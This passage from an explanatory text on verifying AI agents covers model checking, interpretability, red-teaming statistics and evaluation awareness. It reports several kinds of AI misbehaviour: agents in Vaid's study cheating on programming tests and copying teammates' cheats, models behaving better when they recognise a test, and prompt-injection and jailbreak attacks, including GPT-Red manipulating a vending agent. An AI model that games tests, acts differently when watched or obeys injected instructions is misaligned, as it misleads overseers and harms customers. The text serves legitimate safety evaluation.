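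The reply is right about the goal, but the engineer still has to learn which fact is missing. A claim includes a photograph, a tone, a purchase date, a gift note and a customer history, and adding all of these could make the formal model too large to check. The finding that payment follows the order number shows the engineer which two things to separate. It also shows where a guard would help. If staff inspect returned goods and the shop blocks payment until they confirm the fault, the rule no longer depends on the language model's judgement.

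Without such a guard, even a good policy would fail the repaired specification, because any real judge of claims makes mistakes. The shop would need a limit such as P ≤ 0.01 [F (paid ∧ ¬entitled)], which allows at most a 1% chance of a wrong payment, and would have to estimate the agent's error rate from reviewed claims.

Experts can often name the missing facts without any interpretability. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards for the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis. The University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* reports that doctors identified extreme under- or overdosing of fluids or vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) as dangerous choices for this kind of system. An engineer can turn these hazards into specifications. Interpretability is more useful when nobody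 thought to list the fault.

### A sepsis policy with the best possible score

Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors must decide repeatedly how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor to give. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built a formal model of these decisions from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. They divided time into four-hour blocks and used 47 measurements to sort patients' conditions into groups, which became the states. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 25 possible treatments. The transition probabilities come from counting. If C(s, a) is the number of times that doctors gave treatment a in state s, and C(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that the patient moved to state s′, then

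T(s′ | s, a) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a)

Many treatments were too rare in a given state for their outcomes to be estimated reliably. When doctors had given a treatment 20 times or fewer in a state, Choudhary and colleagues assigned it the average outcome of the common treatments in that state. The model therefore cannot represent a disastrous treatment, and a policy that picks treatments at random has a survival rate of 78%, the same as the doctors' estimated policy.

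Choudhary and colleagues chose the threshold of 20 to correct a flaw in the formal model. With a threshold of five, which earlier researchers had used, the best possible survival rate was 96%, although only 77% of the real patients survived. They suspect that policies were exploiting rare treatments that had happened to precede a recovery. The higher threshold lowered the best possible rate to 88%. They found the flaw because 96% was implausible, which supports the verification engineer's view that people can often improve a formal model without interpretability.

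*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses this formal model to verify a learned policy. Gross was also one of the researchers behind the frozen-lake experiments. COOL-MC is a tool that combines Storm with learned policies and explanation methods. The model has 717 states, including an added starting state. Storm calculated a survival probability of 0.8751 under the best possible policy and 0.633 under the worst.

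Gross then trained a neural network to choose treatments based on the 47 measurements. The network first learned to copy the best policy Storm had found, then trained on 25,000 simulated patients while a guard replaced any non-optimal treatment with an optimal one. Storm checked the finished policy and calculated a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible. The policy recommends no treatment in 32.4% of states, and about 54% of patients receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors at some point.

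### Feature pruning and permutation importance

The survival figure does not show which of the 47 measurements the network uses, so Gross applied two methods for ranking them.

Feature pruning removes one measurement from the network's input and repeats the model check. Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum, Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ fᵢ, where fᵢ is the i-th measurement and Wⱼᵢ is its weight in neuron j. To prune measurement i, the researcher sets Wⱼᵢ to zero for every neuron j, which has the same effect as always feeding the network a zero for that measurement. The pruned network is a new policy with its own Markov chain, so Storm can calculate exactly how much the survival probability falls.

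*Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) introduced this combination of pruning and model checking. In one of its simulated tasks, removing the agent's x-coordinate cut the agent's probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi task, removing the passenger's x-coordinate left the probability of completing two jobs at 1.

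Permutation importance leaves the network intact and shuffles one measurement among the patients. For example, a patient with low blood pressure who recently received a litre of fluid might get another patient's fluid value of zero, while the other 46 measurements stay the same. The researcher counts how often the recommended treatment changes. If it changes often, the decisions depend heavily on that measurement. This method also gives a separate ranking for each state.

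Both methods identified the total fluid given in the previous four hours as the most important measurement. Pruning it caused the largest drop in survival, and permutation importance ranked it first in 93.4% of states. Gross suggests that the policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, and that it could fail where the last dose and the patient's condition are no longer correlated.

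### What the sepsis finding supports

The finding is consistent with the proof. A policy that matches the best possible survival rate must choose an optimal treatment in essentially every state that patients reach, apart from differences too small to show in four decimal places. Within the formal model, dependence on the last dose therefore barely lowers survival, if at all. It could still harm patients whom the model represents poorly.

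The ranking also does not show that the policy ignores the patient's condition. It identifies the most important single input, but the other 46 could matter more in combination. Gross writes cautiously in places that the policy "may have learned" a simple rule, but elsewhere states that it relies "almost entirely" on past dosing, a stronger claim that the rankings do not support.

Past dosing may also carry real medical information. *Clinical Application of Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Critical Care Medicine* notes that decisions about fluids must account for how the patient responded to earlier fluids. In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) deliberately included the previous 12 hours of doctors' treatments when describing the patient's state. Choudhary and colleagues warn that abrupt changes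 in vasopressor dose can be dangerous, so a good vasopressor policy has to depend partly on the last dose.

A less flattering explanation lies in the formal model rather than the network. The model assigns rare treatments only an average outcome, so an optimal policy nearly always chooses a treatment that doctors commonly gave in that state. If doctors seldom went from a large dose to none, most of the choices available after a large dose are other large doses. The last dose would then predict the optimal treatment because of the doctors' habits, and any network that copied the optimal policy could pick this up. The link would be even stronger if the recorded dose came from the same four hours as the treatment. *The Health Gym*, which describes a related sepsis dataset, uses the four-hourly fluid total to define the treatment, so the timing in ICU-Sepsis is worth checking.

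The ranking methods also have a weakness. The network learned from about 700 fixed descriptions of patients, and shuffling creates descriptions that match none of them, such as a nearly healthy patient who has just received a huge dose. Training did not determine what the network should recommend for such a patient, so some of the measured importance may come from the network's behaviour on impossible cases.

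Most importantly, Gross did not show the policy failing under changed conditions. The study reports results for one trained policy, tested on the formal model that produced it. *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* reports that learned sepsis policies can change significantly with the choice of inputs, the length of the time steps, the reward and the random seed. A second network trained in the same way might rank the measurements differently.

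### An experiment that would settle the question

An easy first step would be to list the policy's choice in every state and count how often the rule "repeat the last fluid level" gives the same answer. Describing the policy as a simple dosing rule would be fair if the two agreed in 95% of states and wrong if they agreed in 40%. The count would not show whether the policy's dependence on the last fluid level does harm.

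To find that out, researchers need patients for whom the last dose is a poorer guide to their condition. They could build a second formal model from the records of hospitals where doctors gave fluids differently, and run the original policy on it without further training. They would also need a comparison policy that never receives the last dose as an input but does about as well as the original on the first formal model. Storm could then calculate how far each policy falls short of the best possible survival rate in the second model.

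| Original policy in the new setting | Policy without the last dose | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls well short | Stays close to the best | Dependence on the last dose is harmful |
| Falls well short | Falls equally short | The new setting is different in other ways |
| Stays close to the best | Stays close to the best | The dependence is harmless here |
| Stays close to the best | Falls well short | The last dose carries useful information |

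The researchers should decide in advance how large a shortfall counts and train several networks of each type. They should also vary how they group patients into states. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) sorted sepsis patients into 100 groups, learned a policy, and repeated the process from four other random starting points. The later policies recommended the same treatment as the first only 26% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues tried 30 groupings and found no significant difference in the overall properties of the resulting models. The two results are compatible because policies that recommend different treatments can have similar survival rates.

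COOL-MC can already feed a policy false or slightly altered measurements, and Gross mentions such tests as further work. These tests would be quicker than building a new formal model, but giving the policy a false dose can only show that its recommendation depends on the dose. The experiment with new hospitals keeps every measurement true and changes how doses relate to patients' conditions, as would happen if a hospital adopted the policy.

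When the data cannot show whether a formal model leaves out something important, Gottesman and colleagues recommend interpretability as a "fall-back", which means asking expert clinicians whether the model describes the patient well enough for the decision. They also found learned policies that recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients, an error a doctor can spot by reading the recommendations. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured options with almost no record of failure.

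### Bridge maintenance

The bridge maintenance study in *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) comes closer to an experiment of this kind. Each year for 20 years, a neural network decides how much work to do on three bridges, with a budget that renews every four years. Inspectors rate each bridge from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed). Storm calculated that the probability of at least one bridge failing is 3.55% under the learned policy and zero under the best possible policy. The learned policy would therefore pass a specification that allows a 5% risk, even though a safer policy exists.

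Gross tested whether the policy behaved differently near the end of the 20 years by always giving the network a year from the last four-year budget period, whatever the actual year. The failure probability rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. Gross attributes this to the training reward, which encouraged the policy to save money near the end because the simulation does not penalize a bridge collapse after year 20.

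This finding shows what to repair. Real bridges have to stand after year 20, but the formal model stops there, so checking a specification about failures within 20 years cannot reveal that the policy leaves bridges worn out at the end. An engineer who knows about the false-date result could extend the simulation, reward good condition in the final year, or add a specification that no bridge is in poor condition at the end. Gross recommends a cycle of training, verifying, explaining and refining, but does not report results for a refined policy.

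Gross also measured how strongly the network's output responds to a small change in each input, and these results are harder to interpret. When bridge 2 was in the worst condition, the output was more sensitive to bridge 1's rating than to bridge 2's. When bridge 3 was in the worst condition, its rating ranked sixth of the seven inputs in influence. Gross calls this a bias towards bridge 1 and a possible gap in the policy's coverage of bridge 3.

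However, the policy's most common choice, in 33.6% of states, is minor work on bridges 1 and 2 and major work on bridge 3. Bridge 3 may get so much routine maintenance that its exact rating rarely matters. Replacing bridge 1's ten-point rating with three broad bands also left the failure probability almost unchanged, at 3.542% instead of 3.547%, so the policy does not need a precise rating even for bridge 1, the bridge it responds to most. The interpretability result is useful here mainly because it suggests model checking each bridge separately, which would show whether bridge 3 accounts for most of the failures.

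The figures are weak evidence about real bridges. Gross constructed most of the deterioration rates, trained a single policy with one random seed, and assumed that inspectors' ratings are exact, although real inspectors can differ by several points on the same component.

### Co-activation of neurons

The methods described so far rank a policy's inputs. Gross and Spieker (2025), in *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, also examined the neurons between input and output. They used a model checker to collect the states that a simulated taxi passes through while completing its jobs, and recorded the network's activations in each state. They then built a graph that links neurons according to how closely their activations rise and fall together. They ranked the neurons with PageRank, which gives a high score to neurons with strong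 links to other high-scoring neurons.

The taxi completed one job with probability 1 and two jobs with probability 1, so model checking alone does not distinguish the two tasks. However, different inputs ranked as most important for each. For two jobs, they were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs already completed. Pruning these reduced the probability of finishing both jobs from 1 to 0.25, which the researchers attribute to the taxi choosing at random among four destinations. For one job, the top inputs were the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of completed jobs, and pruning them reduced the probability of success to zero. The groups of closely linked neurons overlapped by about 97% between the two tasks, which suggests that mostly the same parts of the network handle both.

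The pruning results confirm that the highly ranked inputs affect this network's behavior, but not that the task requires them. The first passenger's destination is always the same, so a taxi could complete the first job without receiving it as an input. Gross and Spieker also do not report pruning low-ranked inputs for comparison, so we can't tell how much better the ranking is than a guess. The correlations come from only 12 states for the one-job task and 206 for the two-job task, and a correlation between two neurons does not establish that either affects the taxi's choice.

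All of these studies used small simulations with a complete formal model and a short, fixed list of inputs. A refund agent receives free text, so a researcher has no single input for tone or evidence to prune. The researcher can still swap order numbers or photographs between past claims and count how often the decision changes. Tone is harder to test, because making an angry message polite means rewriting it, and the new wording may also change how convincing the evidence sounds.

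## Red-teaming an agent and reading a clean result

Swapping photographs between past refund claims tests one suspicion about the agent. A red team also looks for faults nobody has suspected, by attacking the whole agent as it will run. If every attack fails, the shop has a clean result, but the value of that result depends largely on choices the team made before the attacks began.

### Planning the test

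The team first names the harms it is looking for and the people who might cause them. The shop would list a refund paid on someone else's order and a refund for goods the customer broke. The attacker could be a customer typing into the chat, a thief who knows Ana's name and postcode, or an outsider who can only plant text where the agent will read it. For each attacker, the team writes down what that person controls and knows. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attackers could fill one slot in an email, file or web page. They saw the conversation up to that point and knew which tool call to aim for, but could not adapt to the agent's reply.

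Next, the team fixes the agent's model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory between conversations, and guard. The team then measures how often the language model proposes a forbidden payment with the guard off, and how often such a payment goes through with the guard on. The shop needs the second figure, but the first shows how much the shop relies on the guard.

People or software can carry out the attacks, but the team should set the amount of effort in advance and report it. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a model from late 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). The slower rise suggests that the model almost always resisted in some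 scenarios and gave way easily in others, so the hundred-attempt rate can't be calculated from the one-attempt rate. Longer conversations can also help attackers, and VentureBeat reports that the testing firm Promptfoo's success rate against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when it attacked over several turns.

Testers also have to define a failure before the test. The log of tool calls shows whether the agent broke the identity rule. The entitlement rule is easier to judge in a test than in real life, because the testers invent the claim and so know whether the kettle was faulty. In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, code checked whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a language model scored whether the agent's final reply hid the attack from the user. The definition of an attempt matters just as much. Participants in that study could try an attack many times and submit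 it for judging only when they liked the result. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

When the team finds a failure, the developers repair the agent and the team tests it again. A repair may block the exact wording that worked but miss a paraphrase, so the team should replay the old attack, try variants of it, and then search afresh. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by competing against defending models. OpenAI used its attacks to train GPT-5.6 Sol, which then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. This is good evidence that the repair worked against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence about an attacker the model did not train against, so a fresh search is still important. Results also depend on the route of attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives an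 average success rate of 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that the agent processes. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studies groups of agents, recommends repeating the whole procedure after any change to the agents' resources, model, prompt or rules.

### Zero failures in 3,000 trials

Suppose the team runs 3,000 independent trials of the refund agent and sees no failure. If the agent fails with probability p in each trial, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

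p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

According to the rule of three in statistics, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n. An agent with a failure rate above 0.1% would pass all 3,000 trials less than 5% of the time. The true rate could be zero, but it could also be close to 0.1%, which would mean about 100 failures in 100,000 similar conversations. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the probability that this agent's rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the shop had reason to believe before the test.

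*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used safety test suites. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520 prompts, and the largest has 2,100.

| True failure rate | Chance of 520 clean trials | Chance of 3,000 clean trials | Clean trials needed to bring the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | almost 0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 5% | about 3,000 |
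| 0.01% | 95% | 74% | about 30,000 |

Kaur argues that the value of a safety test depends on how rare the failure is, and disagrees with critics who conclude from such figures that these tests are close to worthless. If one agent fails 1% of the time and another fails 0.5% of the time, a clean run of 520 trials is about 14 times as likely from the safer agent, which is strong evidence. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer agent, which is very weak evidence.

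A buyer should also ask for more trials when a mistake would do more harm. A hospital, for example, needs far more than a shop where each failure loses one kettle. Kaur considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and who starts out thinking the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. This regulator needs 915 clean trials to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

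These numbers all assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many variations on a few ideas. If the shop's 3,000 trials are 120 stories about faulty goods, each told in 25 ways, an agent that handles one version correctly will probably handle the other 24. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each story and ρ is the correlation between their results. With m = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 trials are then equivalent to about 880 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 0.34%, or 340 failures in 100,000 conversations. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends a statistical model of the dependence for formal reports.

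### When the bound does not apply

The bound covers only conversations drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a certain phrase in a gift note always makes the agent pay, but only one in 10,000 conversations drawn this way contains anything like it. The agent then has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. A fraudster who discovers the phrase will use it every time, and if the fraudster posts it online, so will many others. The 0.1% bound is still correct for conversations like the tests, but it doesn't limit the fraudster's success rate.

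Honest customers' requests can also differ from the test prompts. A shop might test its agent in spring with single-item orders, then in December have to handle returns of presents that somebody else bought. Kaur compared the prompts in two popular safety suites with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. By the paper's similarity measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not measure how well the suites represent real attackers.

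A skilled attacker who adapts partly avoids this problem by searching for the rare phrase on purpose, but this changes how trials are counted. If a red-teamer sends a hundred messages and chooses each one based on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the messages are not independent. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh copy of the software.

One such campaign can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign breaks an unsafe agent, and q₀ the probability that it breaks an acceptably safe one. If the campaign fails, the odds that the agent is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the odds fall by a factor of nine. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.85, they fall by a factor of only 1.5, because this attacker breaks nearly everything and its occasional failures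 are mostly luck. A red team's high success rate against other systems is therefore not enough to make its clean result convincing.

To estimate q₁, a shop can give the red team a copy of the agent with a known fault, such as a guard that no longer checks who owns the order. If the team often misses the planted fault, its failure to break the real agent is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Kaur found that AI laboratories often build such reference systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The estimate will be too high if the real agent, unlike the copy, behaves better when it recognises a test.

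### Public competitions and automated attackers

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes the best-known large test of agents, a competition held over about a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 language models, in 44 simulated deployments such as healthcare and shopping assistants. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 led an agent to break its rules. Automated judges scored the attempts, and experts from the British and American government AI institutes heard appeals. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded nearly five times as often as those typed into the chat.

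Participants broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks. A single query was enough to elicit 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and 10 to 100 queries were enough to elicit nearly all of them from most agents. The researchers had selected attacks already known to work, so these figures apply to someone with a good collection of attacks, and a beginner would take longer. Larger and more capable models were not consistently harder to break.

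Those models are old, and the numbers should not be applied to current ones. In the later competition, 464 people attacked 13 newer models, and success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lowest rate in the 2025 contest was 1.47%, according to Gray Swan, the company that hosted both. The fall from 1.47% to 0.5% is not a clean measure of progress, because the two contests used different scenarios and the later one usually counted an attack only if the agent's reply concealed it. Dziemian and colleagues also found that successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so the attackers were not running out of ideas when the contest closed. Gray Swan has since made it a recurring event, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

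Automated attackers have outperformed people in some of these tests. OpenAI rebuilt the later competition's scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Dziemian and colleagues had called their success rates an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn, because their participants knew more about the agent than a real attacker would. GPT-Red's result suggests that this bound was too low, because the participants' skill also limited the rates.

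Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports a similar comparison, announced on 19 October. Anthropic protects its models with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content, and pays outsiders bug bounties for finding ways past them. It compared its automated red-teaming system with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The comparison covered 24 pairs, each combining one of eight questions that the classifiers should stop a model from answering with one of three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and equalled it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

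The margin is too consistent to be luck, even though the 24 pairs were built from eight questions and so are not independent. The result is limited as evidence about agents. Anthropic designed, ran and judged the test, and the announcement does not give the cost or the number of attempts. The target was a filter on what a chatbot may discuss, whereas a refund agent's attackers want it to act. Still, together with OpenAI's result, it means that a shop should give less weight than before to a clean result from human testers alone. In its current safety roadmap, Anthropic (2026) writes that it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness for its own defences against future attackers, because attackers keep adapting.

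Clean results from human red-teamers were weak guarantees even before automated attackers improved. VentureBeat describes an early test of Anthropic's classifiers in which nearly 185 people spent about 3,000 hours looking for one technique that would unlock all ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one. Anthropic then opened a week-long public challenge with eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants held more than 300,000 exchanges with the system, and four teams earned rewards, one of them for passing every level with a single technique. The second test does not prove that the first overlooked something, because the questions differed and the classifiers may have too, but it does show that 3,000 hours without a success guarantees little about the next group of attackers.

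### Agents that see each other's work

Most red-teaming sets one agent against one attacker, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that could read their teammates' work, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions were not to write code to fit particular tests, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

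When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The records came from live teammates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how easy their problems were to cheat on.

Experiments in which Vaid planted the record give a fairer comparison. In these, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The 44% is itself far above 7%, and Vaid suggests this is probably because the agents knew that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests. Telling lone agents this was enough to lead 30 out of 68 to cheat. Part of the jump from 7% to 94% therefore comes from what the agents knew about the grading, and part from the teammate's example.

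Cheats still influenced other agents after being caught. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. After four rounds, 30% of agents were cheating, or 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

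Whether an agent cheats also depends on the model. About four-fifths of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another team's finding that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may not carry over to other settings. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid supplied the first cheat.

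Even with those limits, the study points to a gap in the shop's 3,000 trials if each trial tested one agent with an empty history. Suppose the shop runs many refund agents that read notes on one another's past decisions. A wrong refund marked "approved" would become part of the next agent's input, and the trials never included such notes. The resulting failures would also come in clusters, so even an accurate average failure rate would understate the rate in the worst week. The red team can plant a wrongly approved refund in the shared notes and count how many agents follow it. It should repeat the test with the refund marked "rejected", since Vaid's results suggest that the label alone may not be enough to stop agents from following it.

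### Attacks and proofs

With a verified guard, a red team can spend less time trying to talk the language model into breaking the identity rule and more time testing what the proof assumes about components such as the identity tool and the payment service. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) divides the work this way. Its proofs cover the scripts and the code that passes on tool calls, and they treat the language model as an adversary that may do anything. Red-teaming then tests the language model and the software that runs the scripts. The paper predicts that testing will be enough for most of an agent's skills, with proof reserved for high-impact ones such as making payments.

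When kirancodes randomly tested a verified implementation of zlib, written in Lean, 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified program itself. The only two bugs, one of them in Lean's runtime, were outside what the proofs covered. The test therefore supported the proofs within their scope and also exposed a false assumption that they didn't check.

An attack can also show that a specification is too weak. OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in its office, then attack the real one. GPT-Red got an expensive item marked down to $0.50, had a new item worth over $100 ordered and offered at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The machine's minimum price was $0.50, so a proof that no price ever falls below the minimum would have held throughout the attack.

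Dantas and colleagues found almost no research that attacks verification systems themselves. They suggest trying to plant instructions in the text that a language model uses to write a specification, and looking for indirect sequences of actions that get past a monitor. In the shop, for example, an agent that is not allowed to pay cash to an unverified customer might be allowed to issue store credit and later convert it to cash.

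Red-teamers can also use the model checker's results. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) uses a form of model checking that covers every input up to a chosen size and returns concrete counterexamples, which a tester can try on the running system. In the earlier refund example, the checker found that the agent could verify Ben and then pay out on Ana's order. If a tester follows those steps and the system pays out, the fault is real. If the guard stops the payment, the formal model wrongly allowed it and needs correcting. If the language model doesn't propose the payment, the fault is still there, and a more persuasive attacker may trigger it.

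The checker is still useful after the formal model passes. An engineer can remove one premise at a time, for instance by letting "verify Ana" succeed when the customer is really Ben, and run the check again. Each violation it finds is an attack that would work if that premise were false, so the red team can try those attacks next on the real agent. If one succeeds, the engineer permanently adds the missing step to the formal model, and the checker can then find any other routes in the model to the same loss, including ones the red team never tried.

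## What looking inside the model adds to testing

Red-teamers, whether they invent their attacks or take them from a model checker, usually assume that an agent behaves in a test as it would with real customers. But language models can often tell a test from real use. In the shop's tests, the clues might be a customer called Jane Doe, order number 12345, and a complaint that seems designed to tempt the agent. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, to distinguish tests from real use, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7.

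Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. "Awareness" here means only that the model's activations carry this information and that its behaviour may depend on it.

If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is less informative. Suppose the refund agent never breaks a rule in a test that it recognises, and that it recognises a fraction r of the n tests. Only n(1 − r) of the trials then tell the shop anything about real use, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to

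3 / (n(1 − r))

With 3,000 clean trials and r = 0.9, the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 failures in 100,000 conversations. If the agent recognises every test, there is no bound. The formula also assumes that the agent is equally likely to recognise any test. If it mostly recognises the tempting ones, the shop gets the least evidence about the most important claims.

Testers can lower r by building tests from real conversations. They can also search the chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test", but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Interpretability researchers try to measure this unstated awareness and its effect on behaviour.

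### How a suppression experiment works

The researchers start with pairs of prompts that make the same request, one written like a test and the other like real use. They run the model on both, record the activations h at one layer of the network, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(h | test) − mean(h | real use)

The result, v, is a direction in the space of possible activations. If v represents evaluation awareness, activations should also lie further along it in tests that the researchers did not use to calculate it.

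The researchers then rerun the safety tests with the same prompts, but replace h with h − αv as the model runs, where α sets the strength of the change. If the model behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the tests. To check that the decline isn't simply the result of disturbing the network, they repeat the run with control directions of the same length that are unrelated to tests.

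Suppose the refund agent's tests include 1,000 claims that it should refuse. The unmodified agent pays 10 of them, the agent with v suppressed pays 60, and agents with control directions suppressed pay 20 on average. Interference alone accounts for about 10 of the 50 extra payments, and the other 40 are evidence that awareness of the test had been improving the agent's conduct. If suppressing some of the control directions had led to 55 payments, the experiment would have provided very little evidence of this.

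Suppressing v may also have effects that researchers cannot detect with random controls. Test prompts tend to be tidy, sound fictional and involve moral dilemmas, so v may partly represent "this is fiction" or "this is an ethical question". A model that no longer represents a question as ethical might behave worse for reasons unrelated to tests. To check for this, researchers need control directions for those neighbouring concepts. They can also make the test prompts more realistic and see whether behaviour changes in the same way.

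If suppressing a model's internal representation of being tested doesn't change its behavior, that result is ambiguous too. The prompt still contains the clues that it is a test, and later layers may use them to rebuild the representation.

Anthropic ran an experiment of this type before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. Either the model had become much safer or it was recognising the tests, and more tests of the same kind could not have shown which. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, some misaligned behaviour returned, which suggests that the model had scored perfectly partly because it recognised the tests.

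### Putting activations into words

Suppression tests one concept that researchers already suspect. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) gives an open-ended description of an activation, so it can also suggest things nobody was looking for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented the method.

An NLA consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short text about it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². The idea is that if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the activation's information.

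The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is exact. Their trained NLAs reach between 0.6 and 0.8, so they leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, then limit how far the verbaliser's wording can drift during the main training.

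The texts remain readable but sometimes contain invented details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, an NLA's text might include a king who isn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words. If an NLA produced the claim that a refund customer had threatened to sue, an auditor could check the customer's message and might find only that the customer was angry. Auditors most want claims such as "the agent suspected a test", but these are the hardest to verify because there is no message to check them against.

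Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this problem and tested their measure of evaluation awareness indirectly. The NLAs flagged it more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic. A valid measure would produce both results, but so would an NLA that only picked up how artificial the text looked, whether or not that artificiality affected the model's behaviour.

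Changing the activation gives stronger evidence. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the NLA text suggested that it had already planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers edited the text to be about a mouse, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings, although the method worked only about half the time and some completions were odd.

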